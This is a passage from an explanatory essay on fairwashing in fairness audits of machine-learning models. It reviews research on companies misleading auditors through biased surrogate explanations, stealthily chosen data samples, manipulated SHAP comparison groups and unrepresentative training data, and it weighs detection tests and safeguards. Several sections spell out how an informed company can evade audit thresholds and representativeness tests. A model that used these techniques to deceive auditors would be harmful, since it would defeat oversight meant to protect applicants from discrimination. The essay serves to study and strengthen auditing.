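The results are less encouraging for an auditor who has to choose a threshold. The paper lists average divergences at what it calls 5% and 50% fairwashing for logistic regressions that imitate AdaBoost, which adds up the votes of many very simple classifiers.

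| Dataset | Model's parity gap | Divergence at 5% | Divergence at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida reoffending | 0.21 | 0.101 ± 0.029 | 0.164 ± 0.075 |
| Adult Income | 0.12 | 0.132 ± 0.069 | 0.170 ± 0.117 |
| Bank marketing | 0.07 | 0.033 ± 0.018 | 0.036 ± 0.022 |

On the bank data, the mild and severe cases are nearly the same. The two ranges overlap in 23 of the 24 combinations of dataset, model and surrogate, all except logistic regression imitating a neural network on Adult Income. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the fourfold rise, because the average for the same trees and forests rises only from 0.149 to 0.227. Perhaps the percentages measure something other than the share of the gap removed.

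The overlap can occur even when fairwashing steadily raises the divergence within each random split, because the starting point varies a lot from split to split. The researchers could see this rise because they had both the honest and the fairwashed surrogates for every split. An auditor gets one surrogate from one company and doesn't know what an honest one would have scored.

The starting point also seems to depend on the model. In splits where the black-box model was less fair, the surrogates often had higher divergences. A high divergence may therefore partly reflect the model's unfairness, which the auditor could already see from the decisions, and only partly a dishonest explanation.

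The paper recommends setting the threshold just above the irreducible term. That term is a difference in approval rates, which isn't on the same scale as a divergence, so there is no clear reason why it should be a good cutoff for a divergence.

### A company that knows the test

A dishonest company could also read the paper, so Shamsabadi and colleagues simulated what they call an informed adversary, which knows about FRAUD-Detect and the threshold. It searches for the logistic regression that has the smallest gap while keeping high fidelity and a divergence below the threshold. They tried six thresholds from 0.01 to 0.20.

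On the Florida data, the AdaBoost model had a gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the adversary found a high-fidelity surrogate with a gap of 0.0, which FRAUD-Detect would have passed. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could reach was 0.107. The stricter threshold therefore restricts the company but still lets it hide half of the gap. According to the paper's introduction, a company that evades detection can only achieve gaps above 10%, but this is evidently not true of every threshold.

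The stricter threshold of 0.1 would often flag companies that are almost honest. In the table above, logistic regressions with only 5% fairwashing of the same kind of model had an average divergence of 0.101, so this threshold might flag around half of them. For the other three kinds of model on the Florida data, the averages were between 0.143 and 0.164, so most of those surrogates would fail. Since a threshold of 0.2 lets a company hide everything, no threshold works well on this evidence.

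The "high fidelity" in this experiment was fairly low compared with the other datasets. The AdaBoost surrogates agreed with the model in roughly 66% to 85% of cases, while surrogates on the bank data reached 95% or more, so an auditor might reject many of the AdaBoost surrogates for inaccuracy. The Adult Income results may also make the test look stronger than it is because, as the researchers acknowledge, the search didn't reliably find the smallest possible gap there. A company with a better search program might find smaller gaps than their adversary did.

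This adversary gives the auditor the model's real decisions and manipulates only the explanation. A company that also knew the auditor's other data could adapt to that data too. This concern matters more when the company can also change its answers.

### Honest surrogates also treat groups differently

FRAUD-Detect works best if honest surrogates make similar errors in every group, but several studies have found that explanations fitted without any intent to deceive often don't. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* raises this problem with FRAUD-Detect, noting that large differences in fidelity between groups can suggest fairwashing, but some difference is inevitable when a surrogate is imperfect.

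*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) fitted several kinds of explanation to models of income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, and measured how fidelity differed between groups. For surrogates that explain a whole model, the difference ranged from 0.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

They also proved a rule that generalizes the earlier count of disagreements. Each wrong approval by the surrogate counts as +1, each wrong rejection as −1 and each agreement as 0. The surrogate's gap minus the model's gap exactly equals the average score in group A minus the average in group B. For the lender, these averages are −0.08 and +0.08, which again gives a reduction of 0.16.

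The lender's surrogate has a fidelity of 0.88 in both groups, so an auditor who only compared fidelity between the groups would find nothing wrong with it. Conversely, LIME, a popular method that fits a small linear model around each case, had a fidelity difference of 20.6 points between men and women when it explained a neural network's income predictions, but the average errors differed by only 0.8 points. The auditor therefore has to look at which way the errors go.

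The table gives both measures, in percentage points, for honest decision trees fitted to neural networks. By the rule above, the last column is how far the tree overstated or understated the model's gap.

| Prediction | Groups | Model's parity gap | Difference in fidelity | Difference in average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 2, by sex | 16.1 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Passing the bar exam | 5, by race | 13.7 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
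| Death in intensive care | 2, by sex | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Reoffending | 2, by race | 21.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

(For the bar exam, the last two columns are averages over all pairs of groups.)

On the income and reoffending data, the honest trees got the gap nearly right. LaundryML's rule list for Adult Income understated a random forest's gap by about 7 points, compared with half a point here. The comparison is rough because the models and surrogates differ, but it suggests that an honest surrogate would rarely understate the gap by much on such data. The same can't be said for the bar exam and intensive care data. The intensive care model had a gap of just 2 points, and the error was almost as large, so an honest tree could have shown nearly double the gap or almost none.

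These studies can't give a false-alarm rate for FRAUD-Detect because they didn't calculate the divergence it uses. A difference in fidelity between groups doesn't always raise that divergence, either. If a surrogate copies rejections more accurately than approvals, it will have higher fidelity in whichever group the model rejects more often, even if its error rates for rejections and for approvals are each the same in both groups.

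### Where honest differences come from

The surrogate has less data about smaller groups, but this seems to be only a minor cause of the differences between groups. When Balagopalan and colleagues rebalanced the data used to fit their decision trees so that every group was equally represented, the differences mostly remained, and in one case they grew substantially. The worst-served group also wasn't always the smallest one.

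*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used simulated data and LIME to test possible causes of fidelity differences between groups separately. Changing the disadvantaged group's share of the training data never produced a difference above 1.6 points. The difference reached 27.6 points when the same input was related to the outcome differently in each group, for example if working longer hours raised men's chance of a high income more than women's. A neural network can learn such a pattern, but a simple explanation may miss it. On Adult Income, the fidelity difference between the sexes was still 4.6 to 7.8 points with equal numbers of men and women in the training data.

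Simple surrogates also do badly where the model's behaviour is complicated, which may affect one group more than another. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicted Californian house prices. The surrogate's fidelity, on a measure suited to numerical predictions, was about 0.65 on ordinary test data but 0.29 in low-income areas, where the network's behaviour was far from linear. The study didn't compare protected groups, but if one group lived mostly in such areas, the surrogate would explain predictions for its members less faithfully, even without using group membership.

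*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with explanations written by language models. One measure of accuracy was much lower in explanations about young employees than in those about older ones. Relabelling the young employees as older hardly changed their score (34% before and 32% after), so the cause was the rest of their data rather than their stated age. The two strongest models handled the difficult cases correctly and showed none of the disparities. Although these explanations are prose rather than surrogates, better surrogates might likewise show smaller disparities because they make fewer errors.

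Unfairness in the model itself may be another cause. When Balagopalan and colleagues retrained the bar exam model to reduce its parity gap from 14 points to 9, the decision tree's fidelity difference fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. This result, together with the pattern that Shamsabadi and colleagues saw across their random splits, makes auditing harder, because people are most likely to complain about unfair models, and honestly built surrogates of those models may look the most suspicious.

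When few people complain, chance can also distort the measured divergence. Suppose the suing set has 100 people, with the lender's approval rates, and the surrogate's underlying error rates are 0.12 in both groups. By a rough calculation without rescaling, the measured divergence would exceed 0.1 about three times in ten. With 1,000 people, this would almost never happen. In small groups, the divergence can also become infinite, because one of group B's rates may be zero and the formula divides by it. Shamsabadi and colleagues saw this in some of their runs when the fairwashing was severe.

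To interpret a high divergence, the auditor needs to know what honest surrogates of the same kind would score on the same people. An auditor with the training data could try to find out by fitting such surrogates. With only the suing set, the auditor can show that the surrogate understates the gap and that its errors favour one group, and can ask the company to explain both.

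## Samples chosen by the company

The company holds data on the applicants who didn't complain, and it may offer to share only some of it with the auditor, saying the rest is confidential. If the company picks which part to share, the model may look fair only because of which applicants were chosen.

### A hundred of the thousand applicants

Suppose the lender hands over the records and real decisions of 50 applicants from each group. A random sample would contain about 30 approvals from A and 20 from B, in line with the model's disparate impact ratio of 0.67. The lender instead chooses a sample with 28 approvals from A and 23 from B. The approval rates are then 56% and 46%, which raises the ratio to 0.82, just above the usual threshold of 0.8.

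These counts wouldn't look odd to an auditor. In random samples of 50, the number of approvals typically varies by about 3.3 in either direction, and the lender's counts are off by only 2 and 3. About half of all random samples would be off by more.

Instead of picking individuals, the lender could keep drawing random samples and send the first one that passes. By a rough calculation, one random sample in six has a ratio of at least 0.8, which is enough to pass. Every record in that sample would be real, and the auditor would never see the discarded samples.

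An honest sample of this size wouldn't settle the matter either. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) gives the standard formula for an auditor who estimates a fairness ratio from N cases:

margin of error = z × σ ÷ √N

Here σ (sigma) measures how much the results vary from case to case, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 50 applicants per group, the margin for the lender's ratio is about 0.26, so most random samples would give a ratio between 0.41 and 0.93.

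### Making a chosen sample look natural

A crude way for the company to choose a sample is to sort the applicants into four bins, by group and decision, and draw the number it wants from each bin at random. This method, called case-control sampling, can change more than the number of approvals, and an auditor could check for those other changes. For example, approved members of group B will tend to have higher incomes, so a sample with extra approvals might show group B earning more than an auditor knows it usually does.

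Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, showed how a company can reduce these traces. Their company publishes part of its data, with its decisions, as evidence of fairness. The method gives each of the N people in the full data a probability of entering the sample. An honest company that wanted K people would give everyone the same probability, K/N. The dishonest one chooses the probabilities μ (mu) that

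minimize W(μ, ν), with the probabilities in each bin adding up to the count the company wants

where ν (nu) stands for the honest probabilities. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving probability from one person to another takes more work the more their records differ. For the lender, K/N is 0.1 and the four counts might be 28, 22, 23 and 27. Swapping a rejected member of B for an approved one with nearly the same income takes little work, so the method tends to favour people close to the model's cutoff. It is also fast, taking a few seconds for a few thousand people.

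### How well the method hid the gap

In their first experiment, Fukuchi and colleagues invented a lender that approved applicants from one group at incomes above 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and applicants from the other only above 0.5. Incomes were spread evenly, so the lender approved 70% of the first group and 50% of the second. It then selected 200 of 1,000 applicants so that about 60% of each group had been approved, which reduced the parity gap (the difference in approval rates) from 0.20 to below 0.1.

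The detector had a reference sample of 200 other applicants, with their incomes and groups but not the decisions about them. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest difference between two samples in the share of people below any given income. The test rejected the manipulated samples about 5% of the time, no more often than it would reject unmanipulated ones.

The small samples help explain this result. To show 60% approval in both groups, the company must move about 10% of each group across the cutoff, which creates a true difference of 0.10. With about 100 people per group in each sample, the KS test detects only differences above roughly 0.19. With 1,000 per group, the threshold would be about 0.06, and the test would probably catch the same manipulation.

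The researchers also proved a limit on how well a detector using the KS test can tell a manipulated sample from an honest one, even if it has access to the true distribution. The limit depends on the Wasserstein distance, which the method minimizes. They conclude that any realistic detector would do worse, but this follows only for detectors that use the same test.

They then tried real data, starting with the Florida data, from which they selected 2,000 of 4,000 defendants to hide the racial gap in the risk scores that courts had received. When 60% of each group had a medium or high score, the sample was as close to a reference sample as a random one. On Adult Income, they hid the gap between men and women in a classifier's predictions. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* reports a rerun of their code for this dataset, in which the gap was 0.18 in a random sample and 0.07 in the stealthily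 biased one. The plain case-control sample had a gap of 0.02 and was slightly closer to the reference sample overall, so the stealthier method isn't better in every run.

Partly random decisions make the company's task much easier. If the lender approves some borderline applicants and rejects others with identical records, it can choose approved members of B and rejected members of A without changing the mix of incomes. In the invented loan example, the company could safely show only a 60% approval rate when a fixed rule made the decisions, but any rate from 25% to 95% when decisions were partly random. An auditor whose reference sample doesn't include decisions has little chance of noticing this.

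### Company, auditor and supervisory authority

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, by Valentin Lafargue and colleagues, adds a supervisory authority to the audit, alongside the company and the auditor. The company holds the full data and the model, and gives the auditor a sample. The auditor calculates the disparate impact ratio on that sample alone. The supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator or a court-appointed expert, can demand the full data and check whether the sample is representative.

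The authority does this with representativeness tests, which ask whether the sample could be a random draw from the full data. Most of them work in the same way:

1. Draw many random samples of the same size from the full data.
2. Measure how far each one is from the full data.
3. Reject the company's sample if it is further away than 95% of the random ones.

The tests differ in how they measure distance:

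| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| KS | The largest difference between two cumulative distributions; for yes-or-no decisions, simply the difference in approval rates |
| Wasserstein | The least work needed to turn one set of records into the other |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | How often each kind of record occurs; infinite if the sample contains a kind that the full data lack |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | How similar records are within each set and between the two sets |

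The researchers applied each of the last three measures twice, once to whole records and once to only the group and decision. They also ran the KS test, which uses its own standard threshold instead of step 3, for a total of seven tests.

### Two ways to change the data

A company that wants to pass can look for the smallest change to its data that raises the ratio to 0.8. Which change is smallest depends on how change is measured, and the researchers developed methods for two measures.

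Entropic projection minimizes the KL divergence. It keeps the real records but makes some of them more likely to enter the sample. The lender could reach a ratio of 0.8 with approval rates of 55.6% in group A and 44.4% in group B. It would make approved members of B 1.2 times as likely to be drawn as rejected ones, and rejected members of A 1.2 times as likely to be drawn as approved ones. This amounts to case-control sampling with the smallest change in sampling weights that reaches the threshold.

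Optimal-transport projection minimizes the Wasserstein distance by moving records. One version gradually adjusts people's data until the model changes its decision. This can produce impossible values, such as an age of −1, so a variant moves each value to the nearest one that occurs in the data. A related method changes only the recorded group or decision. It works only if the auditor can't run the model, since running it could reveal that the decision doesn't match. A third method, matching, replaces some records with copies of other real records, using the swaps that raise the ratio most for the least change.

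### Which samples passed

The researchers trained neural networks on seven datasets: Adult Income, five newer sets of US census data and a synthetic set of bank account frauds. The full data included 5,000 people for Adult Income and 20,000 for each of the others. The company's samples contained 10% or 20% of those people.

Samples with altered records were usually easy to detect. On the employment, public coverage and bank fraud data, the KL tests rejected every sample that contained adjusted records or changed labels. Samples made by entropic projection and matching were harder to detect because these methods use only real records. On the income, travel time and bank fraud data, they reached a ratio of 0.8 without detection.

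The researchers also looked for the highest ratio at which a sample could pass all seven tests. They drew 100 samples for each target ratio and lowered the target until at least one sample passed. The table gives the best result from any method.

| Dataset | Ratio in the full data | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
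| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Bank fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

On four of the seven datasets, no undetected sample came near 0.8. The tests worked reasonably well against companies whose models were far below that threshold, but badly against those whose models started close to it, such as a lender with a ratio of 0.67.

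The bank fraud data are an exception, because the ratio went from 0.35 to 1. Only about 1% of the cases are positive, so a sample of 2,000 contains about 20 positive cases. Swapping a few records therefore changes the ratio a lot while leaving the sample almost the same.

These results assume that the company knows the tests, so it can run them itself and discard samples that fail. The researchers consider this a reasonable legal assumption. It is also reasonable in practice, since a regulator would probably have to publish its method.

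Stealthily biased sampling did much worse here than in the original experiments. On Adult Income, only 5 of 10,000 samples passed all seven tests, and none of those had a ratio above 0.47. One reason is that the authority could see the decisions for the full data, whereas the detector in the earlier study could compare only people's characteristics. The researchers also acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, because they set equal approval rates as its target. That requires a bigger change than reaching a ratio of 0.8, and the original formula would allow a company to choose a less demanding target.

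### Why larger samples and several tests help

Larger samples vary less by chance, so the company can skew them less without being detected. If the lender had to hand over the records of 250 applicants from each group, a random sample would contain about 150 approvals from one group and 100 from the other. Only about one random sample in 400 would reach a ratio of 0.8, and all of those would be among the 2% furthest from the expected counts. A test of the two counts at the usual 5% level would therefore reject them all.

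The experiments support this, since the best undetected ratio was lower with 20% samples than with 10% samples on every dataset. The researchers found the same with photographs of celebrities, where the full data had a ratio of about 0.35. Most of their attempts with 10% samples reached 0.95 or more undetected, while the highest ratios with 20% samples were between 0.4 and 0.7.

Using several tests helps because a sample that is close to the full data on one measure may be far from it on another. The methods that adjust people's records keep the Wasserstein distance small, but the KL tests detect them. However, the researchers treat a single failure as manipulation, so more tests also mean more false alarms. If the seven tests were independent and each wrongly rejected 5% of honest samples, about 30% of honest samples would fail at least one. The tests overlap, so the real figure is probably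 lower. An authority could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before each test rejects a sample, but it would then miss more manipulated samples.

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* recommends that auditors require large samples, combine several tests, prevent the company from choosing the sample freely, and keep the right to see the full data or request further samples. Taking the choice away from the company seems the most useful of these, because the company can't steer the result if the auditor draws the sample, though the result is still uncertain.

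### What the sample has to be compared with

Testing whether a sample is representative always requires a second set of data. An honest lender with approval rates of 56% and 46% might send a sample with 28 and 23 approvals, but an auditor can't tell from the sample alone whether an honest lender sent it. More sophisticated statistics can't solve this, because the missing information is about people who aren't in the sample.

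The full data are the best comparison for the company's sample. An authority that has them can calculate the ratio directly, so it needs the test only to find out whether the company misrepresented its model. A failed test doesn't prove that the company did so deliberately, since a lender that sent last month's applicants because they were easiest to find might fail too. The company also supplies the full data and could have altered them first.

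Without the full data, the auditor needs a reference sample to compare with the company's sample. The comparison can show that the company's sample contains the wrong mix of people, but not that the company chose them based on the decisions they received.

### Choosing the comparison group for a SHAP explanation

The same problem can arise inside an explanation method. SHAP, a popular one, divides a model's output among its inputs. To compare two people, it replaces the first person's data with the second's one input at a time, and credits each input with the average change it causes over all possible orders. If the auditor compares members of group B with members of group A, the scores for all the inputs add up to the gap between the groups.

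*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit in which the company has already admitted a gap between groups in the model's outputs. The auditor has each person's output and group. The company argues that the gap comes from acceptable inputs and that the model doesn't use group membership directly. The auditor needs people's full records to check this with SHAP, but for privacy reasons the company supplies only a sample from each group.

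Suppose, for illustration, that an honest SHAP analysis of the lender attributes 0.12 of the 0.20 gap to group membership, 0.05 to income and 0.03 to job tenure. The score for group membership is an average over many pairs of people, and it can vary from pair to pair. The lender can therefore sample group B honestly but choose members of A for whom group membership seems to matter little. (If the model simply added up its inputs, the score would be the same for every pair, and there would be nothing to choose.) The attack picks the weights for group A that minimize

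size of the score for group membership + λ × W

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's outputs for the chosen people and for the whole group. The parameter λ sets how much the company cares about avoiding detection.

The auditor in the paper tests whether the outputs in each sample match those for the whole group, using the KS test and a Wald test, which compares averages. The auditor divides the 5% false-alarm rate among the four resulting tests. Honest samples failed 3.8% to 5.0% of the time, so this correction worked as intended. The company runs the same tests on its own samples and keeps only weights that lead to detection less than 10% of the time.

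Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks on models for four public datasets, with 200 people from each group. The score for the sensitive attribute typically fell by about 90% on the Florida and bank marketing data, and by about 50% on Adult Income and a dataset on crime in US communities. The tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation. A 90% reduction would lower the lender's score for group membership from 0.12 to 0.012. Since the scores must still add up to about 0.20, income and job tenure would appear to explain nearly all of the gap.

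An older attack, which altered the records instead of choosing among real ones, did worse. The tests quickly detected it on the bank marketing and crime data. On Adult Income, it reduced the score by at most about 15%, even after two and a half hours.

The attack changes the apparent reason for the parity gap but not the gap itself, which the auditor already knows. An auditor who reruns SHAP on the same sample will get the same misleading scores. But when the researchers tried to hide gender, marital status and family relationship together on Adult Income, they reduced two of the scores considerably, while the third stayed about the same or grew slightly. The attack also applies only to the common version of SHAP, which replaces inputs without regard to how they are related.

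In this scenario, the auditor could make the attack much harder by choosing whose records to examine. It already has a list of everyone's outputs, so it could pick entries at random and ask for those records. It could then run each record through the model and check that the output matches the list. To deceive the auditor, the company would have to invent records that produce the listed outputs, which is harder than choosing convenient people from its own data.

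## Access to the training data

Instead of choosing a sample of applicants, the company could give the auditor its model's training data. Each record describes a person and includes a label, the answer the model learned to predict. A lender's labels might record whether past borrowers repaid or what its loan officers decided. The model's decisions can differ a lot from these labels, so the labels don't show the auditor what the model decides.

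Suppose the lender's model learned from 10,000 past applications, half from each group, labelled with the loan officers' decisions. In both groups, the officers approved 70% of applicants with strong finances and 30% of those with weak finances. Finances were strong for 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B. The officers therefore approved 54% of applicants in group A and 46% in group B, which gives a parity gap of 0.08 and a disparate impact ratio of 0.85.

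Now suppose the model approves anyone whom an officer would probably have approved. It approves every strong applicant and no weak ones, so its approval rates are 60% and 40%. The gap grows to 0.20 and the ratio falls to 0.67. An auditor who checked only the labels would have found a ratio above the usual threshold of 0.8. A company that trains its model under a fairness constraint can instead end up with a smaller gap than the one in its labels.

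### What the auditor can add to the data

The training data are more useful if the auditor also has the model's outputs or the code that trained it.

| What the auditor has | What it can find out | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Training data alone | Whether labels differ between groups, and which inputs could reveal a person's group | What the model decides |
| Training data and the model's outputs on them | How the model treats these people, and what honest surrogates of it look like | How the model treats new people, and whether the outputs are genuine |
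| Training data and training code | How a retrained copy behaves, and how much copies vary | Whether the company used this data and code for the model now in use |

Auditors benefit from access to the training data mainly because they can use the data to find where a gap comes from. According to *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), companies can hide the cause of a problem from auditors who are only allowed to query the model. An auditor who has both the training data and the model can verify that the company used a fairness-aware training method.

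A model's outputs on its own training records can mislead the auditor, because models tend to fit the examples they were trained on better than new ones. A random forest, for example, can reproduce its training labels almost perfectly. The lender's gap might then be close to 0.08 on the training records, even though the gap for new applicants is near 0.20. To measure the gap for new applicants, the auditor needs to test the model on people who weren't in the training data.

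### Biased labels and stand-ins for group membership

If loan officers rejected members of B more often than equally qualified members of A, a model trained to predict their decisions will probably do the same. With the training data, the auditor can compare the officers' decisions on applicants from A and B who have similar finances. A difference would suggest that the labels are biased, although the officers may have known something that the records leave out.

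Repayment labels don't depend on the officers' opinions in the same way, but they exist only for people who got a loan. Suppose 95% of borrowers in group B repaid, compared with 90% in group A. The officers might have demanded more of B's applicants, or B might simply have had more very safe borrowers. To tell which, the auditor would have to look at borrowers who only just qualified.

Labels about crime have a related weakness, since they record arrests rather than offences. Because police re-arrests have a historical racial bias, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, audited a model that predicts reoffending using the parity gap, which is calculated without the labels.

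Even if the company deletes the column for group membership, other inputs can stand in for it. The college default rates in the Earnest case are an alleged example. To look for stand-ins, the auditor can train a classifier to predict each person's group from the other inputs. With two groups of equal size, random guessing is right half the time, so a classifier that is right 85% of the time shows that the inputs together reveal a lot about group membership. The auditor can then remove inputs one at a time to see which ones matter.

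An auditor who finds a stand-in for group membership in the data still needs the model's outputs to check whether the model relies on it. Someone also has to judge whether the input is a legitimate reason for a decision, as income often is. All these checks require a record of each person's group. Zaccour and colleagues cite earlier research showing that estimates of disparity are unreliable when auditors infer people's groups from other information.

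### Comparing the surrogate with honest ones

An auditor with the training data and the model's outputs on them can build honest surrogates to compare with the company's:

1. Take a random half of the training records, with the model's outputs on them.
2. Fit a surrogate of the same kind and length as the company's, aiming only for fidelity and simplicity.
3. Repeat this with other random halves until there are 199 honest surrogates.
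4. Measure the fidelity and parity gap of all 199, and of the company's surrogate, on the same applicants.

Suppose the auditor's honest surrogates of the lender's model have fidelities between 0.87 and 0.93 and gaps between 0.13 and 0.21. The lender's surrogate has a fidelity of 0.88, which is within that range, but its gap of 0.04 is smaller than all the others. If the lender had made its surrogate the same way as the auditor made the others, it would have a 1 in 200 chance of having the smallest gap of the 200.

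This procedure is an inference from how surrogates work, and an auditor would need to measure its error rate before relying on it. The 1-in-200 figure holds only if the lender used the same method and similar data. A lender that fitted its surrogate to older records, or with a different program, might get an unusual result without trying to mislead anyone. The auditor should ask how the lender made the surrogate and try to repeat the steps.

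The comparison is also less useful when honest surrogates often get the gap badly wrong, as with the intensive care model that Balagopalan and colleagues studied, because a dishonest surrogate might not stand out among them.

A lender that knew about the comparison could choose a surrogate within the honest range. But the smallest gap it could then show would be about 0.13, instead of 0.04, so the test would limit the deception even if it didn't detect it.

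The auditor could also use a program like the one by Mata and colleagues to find all the short rule lists that fit the model well. In the earlier example, the lender could have presented an equally short list with a fidelity of 0.92 instead of 0.88. A lender searching honestly would have chosen the more faithful list. The lender would therefore have to explain its choice, though the reason might be harmless, such as having stopped the search early.

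Finally, the auditor could fit its own surrogates to the suing set and test them on other records to find out how much fidelity a surrogate that isn't designed to mislead normally loses on new people.

All these comparisons depend on the model's real outputs. If the company supplies false ones, even surrogates that the auditor builds in good faith will not represent the model the company uses.

### Retraining the model

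With the training data and code, the auditor can train a replica of the company's model and examine that instead. The auditor can run the replica on data from as many people as it likes, without the company seeing the inputs or changing the outputs.

However, matching the original's accuracy is weak evidence that a replica has the same gap between groups. Two yes-or-no models that each classify 80% of people correctly can disagree on up to 40% of people if they make their mistakes on different people. By the earlier bound for groups of equal size, even two models that disagree on 5% of people can have gaps that differ by 0.10.

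Some variation between training runs is hard to avoid, even with identical data and code. Training often involves random choices, such as the order of the records. The auditor can repeat these if the company saved the random seed, the number from which the program generates them. But results can still depend on the hardware, the compiler and how the machine rounds numbers. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) explains this for XGBoost, a popular program that builds many small decision trees in sequence.

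It therefore makes sense to train many replicas. If 100 replicas of the lender's model all had gaps between 0.15 and 0.24, the auditor would have good reason to doubt a claim that the original's gap was 0.04. If the gaps ranged from 0.02 to 0.24, the auditor would learn little about the original. But if the fairer replicas were as accurate as the others, they would show that the lender could have had a much smaller gap without losing accuracy. The auditor can also discard replicas that don't match the decisions in the suing set, though the remaining ones may still make different decisions about other people.

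### How missing data affected simulated audits

Zaccour and colleagues tested replicas alongside two other kinds of access. They used two datasets, one to predict whether 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years, and the other to predict whether 221,702 low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They trained a model on 70% of each dataset, kept the other 30% for the audit, and repeated this for 100 random splits. Their main results are for XGBoost models, which were right 68% of the time on the Georgia data and 77% on the New York data.

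| Scenario | What the auditor gets | Real audit with similar access |
|---|---|---|
| A | Counts of correct and incorrect predictions for each group | The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights on childcare benefit fraud, 2021 |
| B | Individual records with the true outcomes, and the model's predictions | ProPublica on reoffending scores, 2016 |
| C | Individual records with the true outcomes, and the model's type and settings, but no predictions | La Quadrature du Net on the French family benefits agency, 2023 |

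In scenario C, the auditor trains a replica on 70% of its records and tests it on the rest. These records come from the same source as the company's training data but cover different people. The auditor also knows the correct settings, which makes the task easier than it would often be in practice.

The researchers degraded the audit data in several ways and checked how often the estimated disparity stayed within the 95% confidence interval from the full audit data. They tested the original models, which had fairly small racial disparities, and versions with large ones. They created the large disparities by assigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group. The table gives the lowest and highest results for the four cases.

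| Change to the audit data | Estimates within the interval, scenario B | Estimates within the interval, scenario C |
|---|---|---|
| Only 30% of the records | 64–72% | 65–70% |
| Only 3% of the records | 18–24% | 19–26% |
| Least important input missing | 12–93% | Under 1% to 66% |
| Six least important inputs missing | Under 1% to 92% | Under 1% to 65% |
| 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 49–95% | Under 1% to 65% |
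| 20% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | Under 1% to 24% | Under 1% to 64% |
| Artificial records in place of real ones | 0–7% | 0–8% |

(The "key values" are those of the model's five most important inputs.)

An estimate outside the interval may still show a disparity of roughly the right size, so it doesn't always lead to the wrong conclusion. Zaccour and colleagues found that serious errors were unlikely with complete data on a reasonable number of people, but common with small samples. When the true gap in the parole data was 0.07 against Black people, more than 10% of samples of 1,000, and 25% of samples of 500, showed a gap against White people instead. By a rough calculation, random sampling alone would reverse the gap in only about 1% of samples of 1,000, so the figures probably include other variation, such as from retraining the model for each split.

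An auditor may have to run the model on records that lack some of its inputs. When the model had a large disparity, missing important inputs made the disparity look smaller. An auditor who doesn't know the full list of inputs might not realize that any are missing.

Artificial records gave the worst results. Companies can generate records that resemble real ones without describing real people, which protects privacy. In these experiments, artificial records consistently made disparities look smaller than they were, and one generator, PrivBayes, made every model look fair. A company that offered artificial training data could therefore mislead an auditor even without intending to.

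The researchers conclude that replicas are reliable if the auditor has enough data. For the parole model, the auditor would have needed about 160% more records to get 90% of the estimates within the interval. The table supports that conclusion only when the records are complete. With one unimportant input missing, fewer than 1% of replica estimates fell within the interval for the models with large disparities. The reason isn't clear, but one possibility is that the researchers assigned people to groups according to the original model's predictions, which a replica doesn't reproduce exactly.

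Scenario A did well, although it gives the auditor the least detail. Samples of more than 5,000 people gave reliable estimates even after the researchers added random noise to the counts to protect privacy. True totals of the model's decisions can be more useful for measuring a gap than thousands of training records. But the simulated company always supplied true figures, and a dishonest company could falsify the totals.

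### More queries or a look inside the model

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) compares how much different resources help an auditor. In the paper, "data" means the number of queries the auditor can make to a model. The paper leaves the model's training data to future work, but its results help show what training data would have to add.

In the fairness test, the auditor was a neural network that learned to estimate parity gaps from the outputs of 1,155 small models with known gaps. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except when the auditing network was very small. Access to the models' inner layers reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising because the gap is a difference between average outputs, so it can be estimated from the outputs alone. Training data probably wouldn't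 help much either.

In the test of detecting false answers, the simulated company sometimes answered a query with the model's output for another person, chosen so that the decision changed but the model seemed about equally confident. The researchers measured how often the auditor rated a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one, where 50% is no better than guessing. When the auditor saw only yes-or-no decisions, the rate stayed at about 50%, however many queries it made. Seeing the model's numerical score added 8 percentage points on average, the inner layer closest to the output another 6, and the one closest to the input 5.

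The models in both tests were small neural networks with five inputs, trained on invented data, so the exact figures may not apply to a lender's model.

### Did these data train this model?

Honest surrogates and replicas are useful only if the company handed over the data that trained the model it now uses. The company may have removed embarrassing records, supplied an older version of the data or retrained the model since. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives another example, in which a developer trains a model first on private data and then on the data it declares.

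Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the term proof-of-training-data for any procedure that lets a company convince an auditor which data produced a model. In their version, the company gives the auditor the data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the company saved during training. The auditor then makes four kinds of check:

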